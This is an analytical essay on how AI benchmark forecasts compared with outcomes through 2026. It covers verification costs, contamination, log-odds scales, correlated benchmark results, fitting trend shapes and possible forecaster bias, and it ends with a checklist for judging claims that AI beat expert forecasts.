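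For a 10-hour design project that takes 2 hours to check, AI has to succeed more than 20% of the time to be worth using. At Fable 5's 15.8%, the professional would spend an average of 10.4 hours, slightly more than without AI. At 40%, the average would fall to 8 hours. An improvement that looks gradual on a benchmark can therefore make AI worth using for a whole type of work, so future use is hard to forecast from past use. The calculation underestimates the time saved when people can correct a flawed draft instead of redoing the work, as they often can, and overestimates AI's value when they miss an error.

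In mathematics, Lean checks proofs automatically, which brings c close to zero. Radiology is near the opposite extreme, because the obvious way to check a program's reading of a scan is to read the scan. AI saves much of that time only when a hospital lets someone skip a reading, as the Swedish clinics did. Similarly, a self-driving taxi saves a company money only once no employee has to watch the road for the entire trip, and the company must first convince regulators, insurers and itself that the car is safe enough.

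Automated checking would lower c, but the checker has to be competent too. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for freelance projects and tuned it on earlier models until its pass rate matched human evaluators'. On the newer GPT-5.5, the judge passed 17.9% of the projects, while people passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, along with a crude 3D model that looked nothing like it. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right program to notice the mismatch. The AI judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for tracking progress but not for deciding whether a client would accept the work.

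Safety takes longest to check where failures are rare and serious. Americans die in road crashes about once for every 80 million miles driven. If a driverless fleet covers N miles without a death, the highest death rate compatible with that record at 95% confidence is about 3/N. To show that it is no more dangerous than human drivers, the fleet would need

3 × 80 million = 240 million miles

without a single death. Less serious crashes are more common and give an answer sooner, but even they take months of driving to count. A laboratory can run a new model through a benchmark in a day.

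Liability raises the required standard further. A radiologist who signs a report is responsible for it, even if software helped produce it. If software reported scans alone, someone else would have to accept responsibility for its mistakes, and they might not do so for a program that tested only slightly better than the average radiologist. A person who asks a chatbot to draft an email takes almost no risk and needs no one's permission. This difference probably explains much of why revenue exceeded the forecasts while hospital jobs hardly followed them.

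Physical deployment sets a separate limit that better models alone can't remove. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) starts from the fact that software can be copied but robots have to be manufactured. Even if a laboratory released a perfect driving program, a company would still need factories, charging stations, cars and people to clean and repair them. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that technologies that reshaped the economy, such as domestic electricity and container shipping, each needed more than 50 years of continuous deployment at scale.

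That history is a good guide for taxis and household robots, which need a new machine for every place they work. It is a weaker guide for work on computers. Electricity companies had to wire each house, but an AI company can offer a better model to all its customers on the same day, though they still have to reorganise their work around it. Epoch AI's staff could hand over their chart-making within weeks because they could see at a glance whether a chart was right and try again if it was wrong.

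## Why forecasts missed, and whether the comparisons are fair

Several errors began with the benchmark score that forecasters started from. AI Digest updated the reference scores in its survey several weeks after opening it. Epoch AI found that some respondents with low forecasts for SWE-bench Verified seemed to be working from the old best score of 55% rather than o3's 71.7%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that forecasts submitted after the o3 announcement were generally higher. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was around 30% below the eventual score before the announcement and around 10% above it afterwards.

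The new starting score came from OpenAI's test of o3, but Epoch AI, whose tests resolved the forecasting question, never measured o3 above about 19%.

### Arguing from difficulty

Many respondents reasoned from how hard a benchmark looked. A model can do much of OSWorld by typing commands, without looking at the screen, but respondents with low forecasts tended to say that using a computer requires visual skills that language models often lack. On OpenAI's rating for biological and similar risks, many respondents doubted, probably rightly, that a model could devise a truly new threat. But they didn't expect a model to give meaningful help to people with only basic training, which also raises the rating.

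Forecasts based on problem difficulty can also be too high. Epoch AI's reviewer had expected FrontierMath scores clearly above 50% by the end of 2025 and thought even 75% reasonable. About a quarter of the problems are at undergraduate level and half are at graduate level, so a model that could do most graduate-level work should have scored about 75%. The actual score was 40.7%. The levels are based on what people find hard, but models sometimes guess a difficult problem's answer from an informal argument while failing easier problems.

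The Millennium forecast was only 7% partly because Todd expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that, on the same question, panelists with high forecasts relied on statements from AI laboratories that panelists with low forecasts ignored or dismissed.

### Expecting the older trend to return

Todd wasn't alone in compromising between the old trend and the faster one since 2024. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) describes a similar mistake by a forecaster who had been more optimistic than most. At the start of that year, the forecaster had thought METR's time horizon at 50% success might reach eight hours by August, but it didn't. Horizons had been doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 historically, but the data also fitted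 a single jump with o3 and a return to the usual pace.

The forecaster settled on a doubling time of 170 days for the next two years, which implied a horizon of 80 hours, or two working weeks, by the start of 2028. At that rate, the horizon in February 2026 would have been a little under five hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that month was 12 hours, and even the lower end of its wide interval was 5.3 hours. This forecast was too low, whereas the same person's earlier forecast, made within the previous year, had been too high.

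Forecasters have some reason to expect a return to the long-run trend, because short-term trends often don't continue, as happened with the forecasting bots on Metaculus. But a forecast that falls between the two trends will be wrong whichever one continues.

### Reading percentages on a straight scale

Todd also admits to not having fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large as one from 10% to 20%. A more exact comparison uses log-odds, which for a score p are

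ln(p / (1 − p))

When a score rises from 2% to 4%, its log-odds rise from −3.89 to −3.18, a gain of 0.71. The same gain takes a score from 10% to about 18%, from 50% to 67%, or from 90% to 95%. Steady progress in log-odds therefore looks slow at first, fast in the middle and slow again near the top when measured in percentage points.

Log-odds suit benchmarks because of the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues used to link a model's capability to its scores. Rearranged, their formula is

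ln(score / (1 − score)) = α × (C − D)

with capability C, difficulty D and slope α as before. If capability rises steadily, so do the log-odds. On the imaginary benchmark with a slope of 4, the best models' usual gain of 0.55 units a year adds 2.2 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by nine.

| Method | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady gain in log-odds | 2% | 16% | 62% | 94% |
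| Straight line through the first two scores | 2% | 16% | 29% | 43% |

Someone who extended the straight line would be 51 points too low in the third year, although nothing about the pace had changed.

Log-odds can also mislead. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* points out that designers choose which tasks to include and how to weight them. If they include many tasks of similar difficulty, scores on any scale will jump when models reach that level. Log-odds also assume that a perfect model would score 100%, which is false if some answer keys are wrong. Epoch AI cites estimates that 5% to 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified are faulty.

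### Which benchmarks people count

These mistakes explain why a forecast might be too low, but the comparison with outcomes can also be unfair. Benchmarks with stagnant scores attract few forecasting questions and fewer headlines. Suppose a calibrated panel forecasts results on 20 benchmarks, and ten results exceed its median forecasts. Suppose also that laboratories announce eight of those ten results but only two of the other ten. Someone who counts only the announced results will find that AI exceeded the panel's median forecasts on eight of ten benchmarks.

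Forecasting questions tend to favour AI because they need clear outcomes, and tasks with clear outcomes are also easier for laboratories to train on. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra makes this point about ten milestones chosen in January, which were disproportionately easy for AI because they were selected partly for being easy to specify. Abilities that nobody knows how to measure, such as good judgement over a long project, hardly appear in the forecasting record.

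### Leaked answers and corrected tests

If a fifth of a benchmark's answers have leaked into the training data, a model that solves all of those and half of the rest will score

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60

or 60% instead of 50%. Laboratories can also train on tasks closely resembling a benchmark's. That raises the score without any leak, though perhaps not the ability to do similar work elsewhere. Forecasts of the best score should allow for such training, so a surprise caused by it still counts as a forecasting error. It just says less about progress in the domain.

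In a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, a reader reports that OpenAI now considers SWE-bench Verified increasingly contaminated. The reader also describes a METR study in which software maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the benchmark's tests. Judged by the maintainers' standard, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 8 minutes instead of about 50. These reports are second-hand. SWE-bench Verified is also a poor example for critics of the panels, because scores rose more slowly than forecast even with whatever help contamination gave.

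Leaked test answers can't explain the largest forecasting misses. The mathematical olympiad sets new problems every year, and several AI systems got full marks in July 2026. Nobody had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem for a model to memorise.

Corrections to a benchmark can also create a surprise. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*, it had known of uncorrected errors in only 2% and assumed 10% to be cautious. The best score was 40.7% before the update and 94% in September, so part of the rise may come from the corrections. In the most extreme case, no model could have got credit for any faulty problem, and 40.7% of the whole test would have been

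40.7 / 0.58 = 70

or 70% of the sound problems. Many of the errors probably mattered much less than that. The update also doesn't excuse Todd's forecast of 32% for the end of 2026, which AI had already passed on the old version.

OSWorld changes even more often. A major update in July 2025 altered most of its tasks, and about a tenth of all tasks depend on live web pages. The survey's starting score and final result therefore came from substantially different tests.

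### Ten beaten forecasts can be one surprise

Ho and colleagues' single capability score already suggested that a better general model raises scores on many benchmarks together. A long list of beaten forecasts is therefore much weaker evidence than it would be if the benchmark results were independent.

Suppose a calibrated panel forecasts ten benchmarks. If the results were independent, all ten would land above the panel's medians with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Now suppose that every result depends on the next general model, which is equally likely to be better or worse than expected. If it is better, each score has a 90% chance of landing above the median, and if it is worse, each has a 10% chance. The panel is still calibrated on each benchmark, but the chance that all ten land above the medians is

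0.5 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.1¹⁰ = 0.17

or 17%.

A slow panel, for which the next model has an 80% chance of being better than expected, would see all ten results above its medians 28% of the time, only 1.6 times as often as the calibrated panel. If the results were independent and each kept the same chance of landing above its median, the slow panel would see this about 50 times as often. Ten beaten forecasts are therefore about as strong evidence that a panel is slow as learning that one model was better than expected.

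Real benchmarks depend on each other less than this, as the different results for Cybench and SWE-bench Verified in 2025 show. But the number of model generations is a better estimate of the number of independent tests than the number of benchmarks is.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that two measures of the overall pace of AI progress, Epoch AI's capability index and METR's time horizons, may both show faster growth from 2024 because of a shared flaw. Models and benchmarks influence each other, since laboratories train on what people measure and people write new tests around what models can nearly do.

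### An audit of the measurements

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audits how much public data lies behind the trend lines. Costa had planned to forecast AI milestones but found the data too thin. The audit covers 62 AI systems, 12 benchmark versions and public records up to 12 August 2026.

A trend line relating training computation to time horizon needs both figures for each system, but only seven of the 62 systems had both. Developers of closed models often keep their training computation secret, so 19 of the 27 closed systems had no estimate of it. All 35 systems with downloadable weights had an estimate, but none had a METR time horizon.

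METR also produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results, or 73%. Costa sums the squares of each source's share, which gives 0.542. The inverse is 1.85, so the results are about as concentrated as if they came equally from just under two sources. Even if METR measures carefully, its 52 results share tasks and methods, so an error in those would affect them all.

METR's revision of its tasks in early 2026 shows how a new version can change a trend. Costa compared seven systems measured on both versions and found that a doubling on the old tasks corresponded to a rise of

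2^1.206 = 2.3

times on the new ones. A horizon that doubled every seven months on the old tasks would double every 5.8 months on the new ones, with exactly the same models. A forecaster who had extended the old trend correctly would look too slow.

The evidence for this effect is weak. The 95% interval for the exponent runs from 1.02 to 1.39, so the true difference could be tiny, and the calculation treats the old measurements as exact. Costa selected the 62 systems by hand, largely for the planned study of computation and capability, so the percentages describe only that sample, and METR's large share may partly reflect the selection. Laboratories' private records may be much more complete.

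The audit does give log-odds some support. Six systems had scores on both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. A given difference between systems on MMLU was about 0.98 times as large on MMLU-Pro when measured in log-odds, and 1.31 times as large in percentage points. Six systems are too few to be conclusive, especially since the two tests require somewhat different skills.

### Whether growth is exponential

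Anyone who extends a trend must choose its shape. METR's trend is exponential, meaning that the time horizon doubles at regular intervals. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) argued that a slowdown fits the data about as well. It fitted an S-shaped curve to time horizon against release date, using METR's results for the 15 leading models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. The curve is steepest on 6 June 2025 and symmetrical, so under this fit the horizon could never exceed twice the curve's value on that date.

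They also offer a reason for a slowdown, with a model in which

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is the model's ability before it is trained to reason at length, and "reasoning" is the ability that training adds. Each follows its own S-shaped curve. When one curve levels off as another starts to climb, their product can look exponential for years, but it stops growing if no new curve begins. Ge and colleagues put the steepest point at November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. Their forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then levels off.

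Ge and colleagues tested the curves on the same 15 models used to fit them, which favours curves with more adjustable parameters. The S-shaped curve had an average squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but they acknowledge that this comparison is unfair. They fitted the S-shaped curve to minimise that error, while METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Squared errors in minutes depend mostly on the newest models. Missing a 160-minute horizon by ten minutes adds 100 to the total, while mistaking one minute for five adds only 16. The model with separate base and reasoning curves has a better explanation behind it but fitted much worse than the S-shaped curve, with an error of 204.

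New data soon counted against the simple S-shaped curve. In the same month as the paper, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, more than double that of a model released two and a half months earlier. Cotra notes that of METR's 19 tasks that would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time.

The version with two curves is harder to test because it predicts a plateau from the summer of 2026, when the leading models were already near the limit of what METR's tasks could reliably measure. METR's November update found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly, which counts against an early plateau. But Ge and colleagues are right that a good exponential fit to past data can't show that the next breakthrough will arrive on time.

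### Whether panels are always too slow

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a persistent pattern of AI researchers underestimating how soon breakthroughs will come. The best evidence for a general bias is that the misses span several years, generations of models and groups of forecasters. Scores on MATH beat the 2022 forecasts, scores on the XPT's benchmarks beat forecasts that already allowed for that miss, and AI overtook many of LEAP's forecasts in 2026. *The AI Risk Spectrum* overstates the pattern by counting Steinhardt's 2023 contest as an underestimate, since Metaculus' forecast for MATH that year was slightly too high.

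The direction of forecasters' revisions also suggests bias. If people can predict that a panel will move its date earlier next year, the panel should move it now. An unbiased panel's revisions should therefore average about zero over time. Sarma and colleagues report that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for artificial general intelligence over the past five years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a scale that ends at 10, then rated it again nine months later. The average rose by 0.20 for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters. But these groups all react to the same news, so their revisions aren't independent either.

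Sceptics can point out that most of the large misses concern mathematics, programming and tests that a program can mark, and that many came after reasoning models arrived in 2024. In 2025, forecasters did well even on benchmarks. Some AI Digest respondents gave intervals they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result.

| Question | Share of 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|
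| SWE-bench Verified | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 76.5% |
| Cybench | 70.0% |
| Public concern about technology | 73.0% |
| AI companies' revenue | 57.7% |

The average for the five benchmarks is 81%, almost exactly what it should be. Fewer than half of respondents gave valid intervals, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest.

Cotra's ten milestones for 2026 also show how much the domain matters. For each of five kinds of task, Cotra gave one milestone about an 80% chance of happening by the end of the year and a harder one about 20%, so about five of the ten should happen. By mid-August, AI had clearly reached two, playing a Pokémon game as well as a ten-year-old and solving the olympiad's hardest problem. It had met a third, a publishable mathematics paper, at least in spirit, and could probably make a simple visual novel. Video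 and logistics were roughly on track, though AI was still far from organising a wedding for 100 guests, and it wasn't clear that it could manage a child's birthday party. Cotra estimated that overall progress was 30% to 50% faster than predicted.

Some forecasts about politics and culture overestimated how quickly AI would change them. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecasts for the following five years. Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots, models that write notes to themselves, and the approximate size of the largest training run in 2024. But AI propaganda increased much less than he forecast, and the internet did not split into separate ideological worlds. *AI 2027* predicted that China would merge its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but they still compete. XPT forecasters were also too optimistic about climate technology, which is another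 reason to doubt that forecasting panels underestimate progress in every field.

A defender of the bias claim could reply that we can only score forecasts about checkable tasks, so the lack of large misses elsewhere is partly a lack of evidence. That is fair for judgement and research taste, but less convincing for weddings and propaganda, where forecasters made predictions and progress was no faster than they expected.

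If the bias comes from a few habits, forecasters should be able to remove it. Todd corrected the two mistakes about trends and percentages by the end of 2025 and reports more accurate forecasts since then. Steinhardt's group also did much better in 2022, once it worked from recent trends and known improvements. Both cases involve few outcomes, though, and extending a trend can still produce wrong forecasts. Cotra's trend-based forecast proved too low within seven weeks, while Epoch AI's reviewer, who had used simulations of benchmark progress, was too high on FrontierMath. Nardo adds that extending a trend can't predict how voters or governments will react.

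### Checking a new claim that AI has beaten the experts

Costa lists what a sound forecast should report, including the exact test version and the tools and computation allowed. The errors described above suggest further checks.

- Find the written forecast, with its date and the people who made it. A researcher's remark at a conference is not a panel's median.
- Check the best score when the panel answered, and whether the panel knew it. A stale starting score can account for much of a miss.
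- See whether the result fell outside the panel's interval or only above its median, and how much probability the interval covered.
- Read the resolution rules. A proof can be correct years before it counts.
- Compare the test at both dates. Its problems may have changed, or the newer model may have had more attempts, better tools or a larger budget.
- Ask whether the answers could have been in the training data. New or unsolved problems are much safer evidence than an old public benchmark.
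- Count the models behind the results. Ten records set by one model in the same month are closer to one surprise than to ten.
- Look up the panel's other questions from the same survey, including those on which AI fell short.
- Compare the panel with a trend line in log-odds, drawn only from scores available when the panel answered.
- Before applying the result to another domain, find out who would check the work there and how long it would take them.
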